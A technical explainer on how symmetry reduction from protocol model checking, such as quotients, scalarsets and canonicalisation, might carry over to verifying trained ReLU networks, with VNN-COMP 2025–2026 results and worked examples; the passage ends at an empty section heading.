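# Symmetry and partial-order reduction for verifying trained neural networks

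## What it takes to verify a trained network

Formal verification means proving, rather than testing, that a system behaves as its designers intend. The standard method for circuits and communication protocols is model checking, which automatically proves that a system has a stated property by exhaustively searching its states. Over the past decade, researchers have built comparable tools for neural networks. Verifying a network means proving that the output of a fixed, trained network meets a specification for every input in a given set.

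In both kinds of proof, the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Model checkers have two long-standing remedies. Symmetry reduction treats symmetric states as one state, and partial-order reduction explores one ordering of independent steps instead of all of them. A newer question is whether either remedy can reduce the computation needed to verify a neural network. The answer depends on what the two kinds of tool have to enumerate.

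### States, transitions and properties

A model checker works on a model of the system. Miller, Donaldson and Calder's *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking* defines such a model by a finite set of states, a relation that lists which state can follow which, a set of initial states, and a label on each state recording the basic facts true there. The property to be checked is a formula in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.

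Their running example has two processes that share a resource and must never use it at the same time. Each process is neutral, trying to get the resource, or critical (using it). One of the two holds a token, and a process can become critical only if it is trying and has the token. When that process leaves the critical state, the token may go to either process, and the model includes both outcomes. A state records each process's condition and which process holds the token. Of the 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, only 12 can occur, because a process without the token is never critical.

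To prove that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time, the checker starts from the initial states, follows every transition and stores each state it reaches. If a state violates the property, the path to it is a counterexample, which engineers can use to find the bug. If the checker runs out of new states without finding a violation, the property holds.

Each added process more than doubles the number of reachable states. With n processes under the same rules, the token holder can be in three conditions and each of the others in two, so there are 3n·2ⁿ⁻¹ reachable states, which is 12 for two processes, 15,360 for ten and about 31 million for twenty. Users of model checkers call this growth the state-space explosion, and Miller and colleagues report that it often makes full verification impossible. Much of the growth comes from the different orders in which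 processes can act. If ten processes each have one step to take and the steps do not affect one another, they can still happen in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and a naive search follows all of them.

### A network as a fixed function

Most work on network verification concerns networks built from ReLUs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs 0. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a function f from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers. This function is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, each with its own pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, and within each region f is a linear map plus a constant.

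A specification pairs a set of inputs with a set of allowed outputs. The standard small example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers, five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each advisory. A specification for these networks gives ranges for the five inputs and restricts the outputs allowed within those ranges.

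Verifiers search for a violation of the specification. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) states the problem as deciding whether an input set X contains an x for which φ(f(x)) holds, where f is the network and φ describes bad outputs. Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network meets the specification.

The specification that researchers check most often is local robustness, which Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, define for a classifier with one output score per label. Given an image x with correct label c and a small number δ, the network is robust at x if c scores higher than every other label for every valid image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ at every pixel value i. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the input set is a box in 3,072 dimensions, far too large to test point by point. A proof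 covers only that box, so proving robustness for one photograph of a cat does not establish it for another photograph, or for the same one turned on its side.

Verifiers commonly treat f as a function on the real numbers, but computers evaluate it in rounded arithmetic, so most of these proofs may not hold for the network as executed. For this reason, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new standard language for specifications, allows real-number reasoning only if the person writing the query explicitly permits it.

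### Branch and bound

Nearly all the leading verifiers use branch and bound, a method that bounds the output and splits into cases wherever the bound is too loose. It runs like this:

1. Compute, for every neuron, an interval certain to contain its weighted sum over the whole input set. The crudest way is interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits forward layer by layer.
2. Sort the ReLUs. If the interval lies above zero the ReLU is active for every input in the set, and if it lies below zero the ReLU is inactive throughout. Where the interval straddles zero, the phase is undecided.
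3. Compare the interval for the output with the specification. If every value in it is allowed, this case is finished.
4. Otherwise choose an undecided ReLU and split: one new case assumes that it is active, the other that it is inactive. Each assumption adds a linear constraint on the input and replaces that ReLU by a linear function, so the next bounds are usually tighter.
5. Repeat for each case until all are finished or some input violates the specification.

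A toy network from Swisa and Katz is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs, and computes f = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose the specification requires f ≤ 0.5. Interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU's output between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so f lies between −2 and 1. The upper bound is too loose to prove the specification, and the phases of both ReLUs remain undecided.

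The verifier can start by splitting on the first ReLU. If that ReLU is inactive, x₁ ≤ 0, so x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The second ReLU is then also inactive and f = 0, which finishes the case. If the first ReLU is active, the upper bound is still 1, so the verifier splits on the second. If the second ReLU is inactive, f = −2x₁, which is at most 0 because x₁ ≥ 0. If it is active, f = −2x₁ + x₁ − x₂ = −x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 0. The proof takes three cases, whereas listing every combination of phases would take four. Starting with the second ReLU would take only two, so the order of splits affects how many cases the verifier must check.

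With N undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ᴺ combinations of phases. A linear program can check each combination, because f is linear once the phases are fixed. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Good bounds keep real searches far below 2ᴺ cases. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on a small convolutional classifier of handwritten digits (a convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image). When they computed bounds over the small box around each image, the search explored about two nodes per image on average, and none for the median image. When they computed bounds for the same network and question over all possible images, and applied the box only afterwards, the average rose to about 650 nodes and the time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. So 2ᴺ is an upper limit, and any saving from symmetry has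 to be measured against the cases a good verifier would have visited without it.

### How hard the exact problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a linear specification is NP-complete. A violation has a short certificate that can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one, or rules one out, without exponential time in the worst case. The original proof, from 2017, assumed without argument that a violating input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange repaired it in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) with a certificate that lists whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Given that list, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether any input that produces those activations violates the specification.

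The same argument shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. For the other half of the proof, which shows that verification is NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange encode 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, as networks. One hidden layer and a single output are enough to make verification hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is also NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided they may be deep.

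A single bad input refutes a specification, and anyone can check it by running the network once. But a proof that no bad input exists has to account for every case, and symmetry might shorten that work.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

The best evidence of what current tools can do comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that runs all tools on equally priced hardware with a time limit for each problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving 1,982 specifications and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679 and NeuralSAT with 2,637.

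*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools competed on 16 main and nine additional benchmarks. α,β-CROWN placed first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with a sharper way of bounding. It encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines, carries the resulting linear bounds through the network on a graphics processor, and tunes them by gradient ascent. Its developers' main addition in 2025 discards parts of the input set that the search has already shown to be safe. On one family of control problems that cut the problem size and the running time by more than half.

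SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, looks for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits a problem into cases. It proved 544 specifications, while the winner proved 1,982. This is only a rough measure of how much verification depends on splitting, because the two tools ran on different machines and the proposers of some benchmarks had removed problems that bounds alone could settle. Still, most of the proofs seem to need splitting.

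The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the main benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | fully connected | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | convolutional | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
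| TinyImageNet | convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | attention-based | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training | convolutional | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | convolutional, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

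Parameter count seems to be a poor guide to difficulty. The winner easily handled the largest network in the competition, while more than a third of the problems on transformers with some 70,000 parameters remained open. Time limits and the choice of problems differ between benchmarks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. I doubt that result somewhat, because the next best tool proved 123 and the proposers had filtered out problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed.

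Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left open, 190 belong to five benchmarks of robustness questions about image classifiers. The difficulty persists even when developers train a network so that its robustness can be proved. Before the competition, the proposer of the certified-training benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such networks, with up to 1,000 seconds for each question. Of these runs, 2,994 ended without an answer, including 14 per cent of the runs on the worst network.

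These tools cannot verify large language models. In safeNLP, a benchmark about chatbots, a language model converts sentences into vectors beforehand, and the verifier checks only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers.

None of the descriptions of the thirteen tools or the benchmarks mentions symmetry. Several newer benchmarks had no description when the organisers wrote their report, including isomorphic_acasxu_2026, whose name might suggest symmetry. The name most likely comes from VNN-LIB 2.0, where Roy and colleagues call two networks isomorphic if they have the same graph of operations but different weights, as a network does before and after retraining. A verifier may then reuse bounds from one network on the other, but this involves no symmetry of the inputs.

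### Groups, orbits, invariance and equivariance

Algebra describes symmetries using groups. A group is a set of transformations that includes the identity, which changes nothing. Applying two transformations from the set in a row (composition) gives a transformation in the set, and so does undoing one (taking its inverse). For example, the rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Mathematicians write G for the group and |G| for the number of its elements, which is four here.

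The orbit of an image is the set of all images that the group turns it into. It usually contains four images. An image that looks the same after a half-turn but not after a quarter-turn has an orbit of two, and a blank image has an orbit of one.

Here g·x denotes the input x after the transformation g. A function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x, so transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so transforming the input transforms the output to match. A network that detects whether a microscope slide contains a tumour should be invariant under rotation. One that marks the tumour's pixels should be equivariant, because the marking should rotate with the slide. A network that classifies handwritten digits should be neither, since a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9.

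Set inputs have a much larger symmetry group. A network that processes a collection of objects, such as the points recorded by a laser scanner, has to receive them in some order even though the order means nothing. The reorderings of n objects form a group with n! elements, which is more than 3.6 million for ten objects. If all the objects differ, the orbit of a list also has n! elements. The sum of the objects' weights is invariant under reordering. A list of each object's share of the total weight is equivariant, because swapping two objects also swaps their shares.

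The two-process protocol has its own symmetry. Swapping the process names throughout a state, including the token, gives another state of the system. This swap and the identity form a group of two elements, which divides the 12 reachable states into six pairs, called orbits. Because the property treats both processes alike, a checker can examine just one state from each orbit.

Ordinary training does not force a network to be exactly invariant under rotation, but for a network that is, a similar reduction looks possible, in which solving one robustness problem could settle four. The processes in a protocol are typically copies of one program, whereas training gives every neuron its own weights. A network also has no processes whose steps can interleave, since its layers run in a fixed order. Protocol verification and network verification both face exponentially many cases, but these differences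 make it unclear whether symmetry and partial-order reduction carry over from protocols to networks.

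## How model checkers exploit symmetry

Checking one state from each of the six pairs in the two-process protocol halves the work, but is safe only if those six states behave like the original 12. Emerson and Sistla (1996), in *Symmetry and Model Checking*, proved a theorem that guarantees this for a wide class of properties. Edmund Clarke and colleagues independently reached a similar result.

### Automorphisms and quotients

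A permutation g of the process names acts on a state s by renaming the processes throughout it, which gives the state g·s. The permutation is an automorphism of the system if it maps every initial state to an initial state and preserves the transitions, meaning that whenever state t can follow state s, g·t can follow g·s.

The swap is an automorphism of the two-process protocol if either process may start with the token, because both processes follow the same rules and either may receive the token later. It would not be an automorphism if a process leaving its critical state always passed the token to process 1. Near, rough and virtual symmetry are weaker notions for systems that do not meet the definition. The automorphisms of a system form a group, and a checker can use the whole group or any subgroup G.

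To build the quotient, the checker picks one representative from each orbit, and these representatives are the quotient's states. The quotient has a transition from representative r to representative q if some state in the orbit of r has a transition to some state in the orbit of q. In the two-process protocol, the representatives can be the states in which process 1 holds the token. Process 1 is then neutral, trying or critical, and process 2 is neutral or trying, which gives the six states.

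### Why the quotient gives the right answers

If we replace every state on a path of the system with its representative, we get a path of the quotient by definition. For the converse, suppose the quotient has a transition from r to q, and let s be any state in the orbit of r. Some state u in that orbit has a transition to some state v in the orbit of q. Since s and u share an orbit, some g in G maps u to s. Because g is an automorphism, s has a transition to g·v, which is also in the orbit of q. Repeating this argument turns a path of the quotient into a path of the system starting at s. The same construction converts a counterexample in the quotient into a real run of the system that an engineer can replay.

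Two systems are bisimilar if every step of either one has a matching step in the other. For a property to have the same truth value in the quotient, it must also treat all states in an orbit alike. A temporal formula is symmetric under G if each of its largest parts without temporal operators such as "always" has the same truth value at every state of an orbit. Emerson and Sistla proved that a symmetric formula holds at a state exactly when it holds at the state's representative in the quotient. The proof is by induction on the formula's structure. The parts without temporal operators agree across each orbit by assumption, and the matching of paths preserves this agreement through each operator. The theorem covers the very expressive temporal logics CTL\* and the mu-calculus.

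"Processes 1 and 2 are never both critical" is symmetric, since the swap only exchanges the two names. A checker can therefore prove it from the six representatives. "Process 2 is never critical" is not symmetric, and the quotient gives the wrong answer. Process 1 holds the token in all six representatives, so process 2 is critical in none of them, but it can become critical in the full system. *Automatic Techniques for Detecting and Exploiting Symmetry in Model Checking* (Donaldson, 2007) gives the same example for a similar protocol. The quotient would give the right answer if the representatives happened to be the states in which process 2 holds the token.

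The theorem does not cover some properties that look symmetric, such as "for every process, whenever it is neutral, it will eventually become critical". Renaming the processes leaves the whole property unchanged, but its parts refer to individual processes inside temporal operators. The quotient does not track which process is which from one step to the next, so it cannot show whether the process that becomes critical is the one that was neutral.

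Emerson and Sistla address this by checking the property for one process at a time, using only the permutations that leave that process in place. These permutations form the property's stabiliser, which has (n − 1)! elements for n interchangeable processes instead of n!, usually still a large number. If the starting state is itself symmetric, one check is enough, because a permutation carries the proof for process 1 over to every other process. They also describe an annotated quotient, which labels each transition with the permutation that the checker applied there. This lets the checker track an individual process, but makes the search up to n times larger.

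### The search

A checker that first built the full system and then collapsed it would save very little. In practice it builds the quotient directly:

1. Replace each initial state by its representative, store it and put it on a list of states to explore.
2. Take a state off the list and compute its successors by running the program's ordinary rules.
3. Replace each successor by its representative.
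4. If that representative is new, check the property there, store it and add it to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

In *Better Verification Through Symmetry*, Ip and Dill (1993) added this search to Murφ, a model checker developed at Stanford for hardware protocols. They changed the ordinary search only by mapping states to representatives. The checker never holds the full state space in memory, so it can finish on systems whose state space would not fit. It can also apply partial-order reduction in the same search by skipping some successors in step 2.

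One step of the two-process protocol illustrates the mapping. Suppose process 1 is critical and process 2 is trying. When process 1 leaves the critical section, it becomes neutral and the token goes to either process. If process 1 keeps the token, the new state is already a representative. If process 2 gets it, the checker swaps the names, so process 1 is trying with the token and process 2 is neutral. The checker stores this swapped state unless it is already stored.

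### How much smaller the quotient is

Suppose ten interchangeable processes can each be neutral, trying or critical, and every combination can occur. There are then 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Two states lie in the same orbit exactly when they have the same number of processes in each condition, so each orbit corresponds to one way of dividing ten processes into three counts. The quotient therefore has 12 · 11 / 2 = 66 states, a reduction of about 895-fold.

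The reduction is much smaller than the size of the group, 10! = 3,628,800, because many permutations leave a given state unchanged. For example, swapping two neutral processes has no effect. The size of a state's orbit is |G| divided by the size of its stabiliser, the set of permutations that leave the state unchanged. The state with all ten processes neutral is alone in its orbit. A state with nine processes neutral and one trying has an orbit of ten states. The largest orbits, in which the three local states have counts of 4, 3 and 3, contain 10!/(4! · 3! · 3!) = 4,200 states.

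Since no orbit has more than |G| members, a system with |S| states has at least |S|/|G| orbits. In this example the bound is 59,049/3,628,800, or about 0.016, which is useless because the quotient must have at least one state. The bound is accurate when most states have little symmetry of their own. In one of Ip and Dill's tests, described below, the group had 12 elements and the system had 91,254 states, so the quotient had to have at least 7,605 states, and it had 7,741.

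The saving therefore depends on both the group and the states. For processes with a fixed number l of local states, Emerson and Sistla compare roughly lⁿ states in the system with nˡ in the quotient, so exponential growth becomes polynomial. For the token protocol with n processes, the number of reachable states falls from 3n·2ⁿ⁻¹ to 3n, because the quotient distinguishes states only by the token holder's condition and how many other processes are trying. With 20 processes, the number falls from about 31 million to 60.

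Other systems gain much less. In Emerson and Sistla's example protocol, each process is either neutral or critical and may become critical only if no other process is. The protocol has n + 1 reachable states, one with every process neutral and one for each process that might be critical, and the quotient has two. With ten processes, a group of 3.6 million permutations reduces the system from 11 states to two. If processes are arranged in a ring and communicate only with their neighbours, the symmetries are the n rotations and n reflections, so the reduction can't exceed a factor of 2n.

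### The cost of finding representatives

Step 3 of the search can take a lot of computation. The underlying problem, called the orbit problem, is to decide whether some permutation in the group turns one given state into another. Clarke, Emerson and colleagues show in *Symmetry Reductions in Model Checking* that this is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for graph isomorphism when these tools were built.

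Deciding whether two states share an orbit includes graph isomorphism as a special case. A list of zeros and ones can represent a graph, with one entry for each pair of vertices and a 1 wherever an edge joins the pair. Renaming the vertices rearranges the list. Two graphs are isomorphic exactly when some renaming turns one list into the other, that is, when the lists share an orbit.

Checkers usually avoid comparing pairs of states by computing a standard representative for each state they meet, a step called canonicalisation. The natural choice is the lexicographically least member of the orbit, the one that would come first in a dictionary. Finding it is NP-hard for groups in general, but Clarke and colleagues list common cases in which it is easy:

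- If all the processes are interchangeable, the checker sorts their local states. With the order neutral, trying, critical, the state (T, N, C, N) becomes (N, N, T, C).
- If the group is small, such as the rotations of a ring, the checker tries every permutation.
- If the group is a suitable combination of easy groups, the checker handles the parts in turn. An example is a system with interchangeable clients and, separately, interchangeable servers.
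- If swaps of two processes generate the whole group, the least state is also easy to find.

Sorting is no longer enough when processes store one another's names, because renaming one process then changes the contents of others. Donaldson describes two strategies for this case in SymmSpin, an extension of the model checker SPIN. The sorted strategy sorts one important array in the state and rearranges everything else to match. It is fast, but two states from the same orbit may get different representatives. The segmented strategy tries every permutation that sorts the array and keeps the smallest result. It takes longer but always gives each orbit a unique representative.

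Donaldson's package, TopSPIN, extends this approach to other groups. It uses computer algebra software to analyse the group and choose a suitable method. Six interchangeable processes running Peterson's mutual exclusion protocol can be permuted in 720 ways, but TopSPIN needs only 15 of these permutations. It applies them to a state repeatedly, keeping any result that is smaller, until none of them makes the state smaller. For groups with no convenient structure, such as the symmetries of a hypercube network, it uses a local search that may reach different representatives for states in the same orbit.

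### When one representative per orbit is too expensive

A checker can store several states from the same orbit and still reach the same verdict, with some extra work, as long as it keeps at least one representative of every orbit. Ip and Dill measured this trade-off on a cache coherence protocol from Stanford's DASH multiprocessor. The protocol keeps the processors' private copies of shared memory consistent. Their model had one memory address holding one bit. With p processors, the symmetry group had p! · 2! elements, because the processors could be swapped with one another and so could the two data values.

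The experiments compared an ordinary search with two versions of symmetry reduction. Full canonicalisation tried all the permutations and kept the smallest state. Normalisation, which takes less computation, did this only for the most significant part of the state, then applied one of the permutations that made that part smallest to the rest.

| Processors | No reduction | Full canonicalisation | Normalisation |
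|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,694 states, 12 s | 425 states, 48 s | 429 states, 7 s |
| 3 | 91,254 states, 23 min | 7,741 states, 4.5 h | 9,002 states, 13 min |
| 4 | exceeded 80 MB | exceeded 36 h | 206,169 states, 36 h |

With three processors, full canonicalisation removed 92 per cent of the states but took almost 12 times as long as searching without reduction. Normalisation removed 90 per cent and cut the time by a little over 40 per cent. The number of states removed is a poor predictor of the time saved, because canonicalisation can take more time than the smaller search saves. With four processors, only the search with normalisation finished.

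Symbolic model checkers, which handle whole sets of states at once, face a different difficulty. They encode each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that represents a logical formula compactly by merging identical parts. The obvious way to build a quotient symbolically requires a BDD for the orbit relation, the set of all pairs of states that share an orbit. Donaldson cites a proof that, when the group can move any process into any other's place, the size of this BDD is at least exponential in the number of processes or the number of local states per process, whichever is smaller. Roughly speaking, the BDD must check whether two lists of local states match regardless of order, which requires separate nodes for the many possible tallies of each list's contents.

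Clarke and colleagues avoid the full orbit relation by using only a small set of permutations. The set need not be a group, but it must contain the identity and the inverse of each of its members. For every state, it must also contain a permutation that maps that state to a representative.

They built this method into a symbolic checker called SYMM and tried it on a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several modules may use a shared connection. Modules with the same priority are interchangeable. The representatives were the states in which the first module of a priority class wins, and SYMM used the permutations that swap that module with another of its class. They checked that the arbiter never picks two winners. With ten modules of equal priority, symmetry cut the time from 163 to 37 seconds and shrank the largest BDD about 50-fold. With two classes of ten modules, the time fell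 from 1,172 to 126 seconds. With two classes of 12, the search with symmetry took about 198 seconds, while the ordinary search did not finish in the time allowed. These gains are large given that the method uses only a fraction of the available permutations, but the user had to supply the symmetries by hand.

Counter abstraction avoids the orbit problem when all the processes are interchangeable. It rewrites the program so that a state records only how many processes are in each condition. The state (T, N, C, N, N) becomes "three neutral, one trying, one critical". The rules change to match, so "a neutral process starts trying" becomes "if the neutral count is above zero, subtract one from it and add one to the trying count". All the states in an orbit have the same counts, so the checker doesn't need to compute representatives, and an ordinary model checker can run the new program. In Donaldson's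 example, a five-process protocol without a token, this reduces the number of states from 112 to 11.

The method needs one counter for each local state, which becomes a problem when the processes are complicated. A process with 20 yes-or-no variables has up to 2²⁰ (about a million) local states, and the rewritten program may need a counter for each. Donaldson calls this local state explosion. So counting works best for large numbers of simple components.

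### Finding the symmetry

Model checkers look for symmetry in the program that describes the system, which is usually far smaller than the state graph. A tool could compute the automorphisms of the state graph itself, but it would first have to build the whole graph, and it could then check the property on that graph directly.

Ip and Dill's solution was to add a data type called the scalarset to Murφ. Programmers normally number processors, although the protocol rarely depends on the numbers. A scalarset treats them as an unordered set of names. A program may assign these names, test whether two are equal and use them to index an array, but it may not do arithmetic with them, test which of two is larger or mention a particular one. It may also loop over a scalarset, as long as the result does not depend on the order. Donaldson gives an example of a loop that breaks this rule by copying the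 current name into a variable on each pass. The variable always ends up holding the last name, which singles that name out from the others.

Under these rules, the program cannot distinguish between names, and Ip and Dill prove that every permutation of the names is an automorphism. The compiler checks the rules and can report operations that accidentally break the symmetry. Other tools adopted the idea, including SymmSpin and the symbolic checker SMV. In *Exploiting Symmetry*, a tutorial page for SMV, the user declares 32 index values interchangeable by changing one keyword in the type declaration.

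Scalarsets can also describe data. A cache protocol moves values around, but its behavior doesn't depend on what they are. The values can therefore form a scalarset that never indexes an array, which makes the protocol data-independent. If a state has N places to store a value, at most N different values can appear in it, and renaming them gives an equivalent state that uses only the first N names. Adding more than N values to the type therefore creates no new orbits.

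Ip and Dill call this data saturation. For their cache protocol, they give N as the number of addresses times one more than the number of processors. With three processors and one address, a check with four data values covers memory words of any size, even an infinite set of values. This differs in kind from the 12-fold reduction in the table, because a finite search settles an infinite problem. The argument requires that the program only copy values and test them for equality, so it does not carry over directly to ReLU networks, which multiply and add their inputs.

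Scalarsets describe systems in which any member of a set can be swapped with any other. For rings, trees and other layouts, a tool can find symmetries by examining how the processes communicate. Emerson and Sistla draw a graph with one vertex for each process and an edge between any two that share a variable. They assume that all the processes run the same program and that each treats its neighbours alike. Under these assumptions, every symmetry of this small graph is an automorphism of the whole system. With n processes, the graph has n! symmetries if every process communicates with every other, and 2n if the processes form a ring. Clarke and colleagues extended the result to systems with several types of process and with variables that more than two processes share.

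Donaldson automated this approach for message-passing programs. His tool SymmExtractor reads a program written for SPIN, builds a diagram of which processes use which channels, and computes the diagram's symmetries. It then keeps the largest group of symmetries that is consistent with the program text. TopSPIN uses this group in its search, so the user does not need to declare anything. The method misses some symmetries. For the hypercube network, SymmExtractor could not find the full group, and Donaldson entered it by hand.

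He also argues that no tool of this kind can find every symmetry with little computation. Suppose a program's processes are identical except for one instruction, which only process 1 may execute, and only when some condition holds. If process 1 can never reach that instruction with the condition true, the instruction has no effect and all the processes are interchangeable; otherwise, the symmetry is broken. To decide which is the case, a tool must determine whether the system can reach a particular kind of state, which is the problem model checking is meant to solve. Practical tools therefore either forbid such instructions or assume that they break the symmetry, and so may use a smaller symmetry group than the system actually has.

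## Checking one input per orbit in an exactly symmetric network

Networks also have a quotient theorem. Its proof is much shorter than the one for protocols because a network has no transitions to preserve. The theorem only requires the network, the input set and the specification to share a symmetry.

### The quotient theorem for networks

Let G be a group of transformations of the inputs. Each g in G comes with a transformation ρ(g) of the outputs, and these compose in the same way as the elements of G. For the tumour-marking network, g rotates the slide and ρ(g) rotates the marking. For an invariant network, ρ(g) is always the identity. Let X be the input set, Y the set of allowed outputs and D a part of X. Suppose that

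- f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x) for every g in G and every x in X;
- every g maps X to itself, and every ρ(g) maps Y to itself;
- D contains at least one member of every orbit in X.

Then the network meets the specification on all of X exactly when it meets it on D.

For the proof, suppose the network meets the specification on D, and let x be any point in X. D contains some point g·x in the orbit of x, so f(g·x) lies in Y. Equivariance gives f(x) = ρ(g⁻¹)f(g·x), and ρ(g⁻¹) maps Y to itself, so f(x) lies in Y too. The other direction holds because D is a subset of X.

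Checking D gives the same verdict as checking all of X, because a counterexample in D violates the original specification and every counterexample in X has a transformed copy in D. If D contains several members of an orbit, the verifier does some extra work but the verdict is still correct, as with Ip and Dill's normalisation.

The conditions on X and Y exclude some specifications. Suppose a collision-avoidance network is equivariant under mirror reflection, which swaps its advisories to turn left and right. "Never turn left" is then not a symmetric specification. If D contains only encounters where the other aircraft approaches from the left, a proof on D does not rule out left turns when it approaches from the right. Emerson and Sistla's remedy for individual processes also works here. It replaces G with the stabiliser of the specification, the set of transformations that map both X and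 Y to themselves. For an invariant network, only X matters because ρ(g) leaves every Y unchanged.

A natural choice of D is a fundamental domain, a connected region that represents the orbits. *Group invariant machine learning by fundamental domain projections* (2022) gives the half-plane x > 0 as a fundamental domain for the half-turn of the plane, (x, y) → (−x, −y). D must also include the boundary x = 0 to cover the orbits there. For n interchangeable numbers, D can be the set of sorted lists. This set is defined by n − 1 linear inequalities, which a verifier can treat like the constraints it adds when it splits.

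### A worked example

The network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes the distance between two numbers. Let X be the unit square and let the specification be f ≤ 1. Swapping the inputs swaps the two terms, so f is invariant under the group made up of the swap and the identity.

A verifier that ignores the symmetry finds that both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so both ReLUs are undecided and interval arithmetic gives only f ≤ 2. The verifier then splits the proof into two cases on the first ReLU. If the first ReLU is active, the second is inactive and f = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. If the first is inactive, f = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

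By symmetry, the verifier only needs to check the half of the square where x₁ ≥ x₂. The first ReLU is active throughout this half and the second is inactive, so f = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and the verifier doesn't need to split. It must use the constraint x₁ ≥ x₂ when it computes its bounds, because the smallest box containing this half is the whole square, and bounds computed over that box would not benefit from the symmetry.

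The half-square is one of the two cases that the split would have produced, and we don't need to check the other because of the symmetry. Tjeng and colleagues suggest halving the input set as a general way to split a verification problem, which could help when it leaves far fewer undecided ReLUs.

Better bounds can remove the saving. When a weighted sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two ReLUs gives (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1, which proves f ≤ 1 on the whole square without a split. So symmetry saves one case with interval arithmetic but none with the straight-line bounds that α,β-CROWN computes.

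A small change to the network restores the saving. Let the output be f − x₁ − x₂, which is also invariant, and require it to be at most 0. The straight-line bounds now give an upper bound of 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is 1 at the corner (0, 0), so the verifier must split the square into two cases. On the half-square, the output is −2x₂, which is never positive, so one case is enough.

The effect grows with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has one ReLU for each difference xᵢ − xⱼ between n inputs. On a cube of inputs, all n(n − 1) ReLUs are undecided, and their phases depend on which of the n! orderings the inputs are in. On the sorted lists, every ReLU is decided, so five inputs require one case instead of up to 120. The example is favourable because each ReLU switches exactly where two inputs are equal. In a typical trained network, many ReLUs would switch inside D and stay undecided.

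*Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) uses the same argument to show that ReLU networks with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of n numbers exactly for n up to 12. Earlier constructions reached n = 5. The candidate networks and the maximum are both invariant under reordering, so it suffices to show that they agree on lists sorted in increasing order. On these lists, the maximum is the last number, and enough ReLUs become linear to reduce the problem to a finite system of linear equations, which a computer solves in exact fractions. For n = 12, this means checking one ordering instead of 479,001,600. However, these networks are symmetric by design, and training does not normally produce symmetric networks.

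For some trained networks, the whole symmetry group can be used. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, and its output does not depend on how the nodes are numbered. In *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking*, Zhang, Walz and colleagues (2023) search for the molecule with the best predicted property. The same search can prove that no molecule scores above some limit. Without symmetry reduction, the solver may check a molecule with N atoms once for each of its N! numberings.

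Zhang and colleagues add constraints that rule out most numberings. In one example, a graph with six nodes has 720 numberings. Fixing which node comes first leaves 120, and ordering the other nodes by their lists of neighbours leaves four. They prove that every graph has at least one numbering that satisfies the constraints, so D meets every orbit. A general-purpose solver would struggle to find this symmetry by itself because it works with the variables of the optimisation problem, not the graph. For one graph of four nodes, with only 24 numberings, the problem has 1,027 variables.

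### Why a single robustness query gains little

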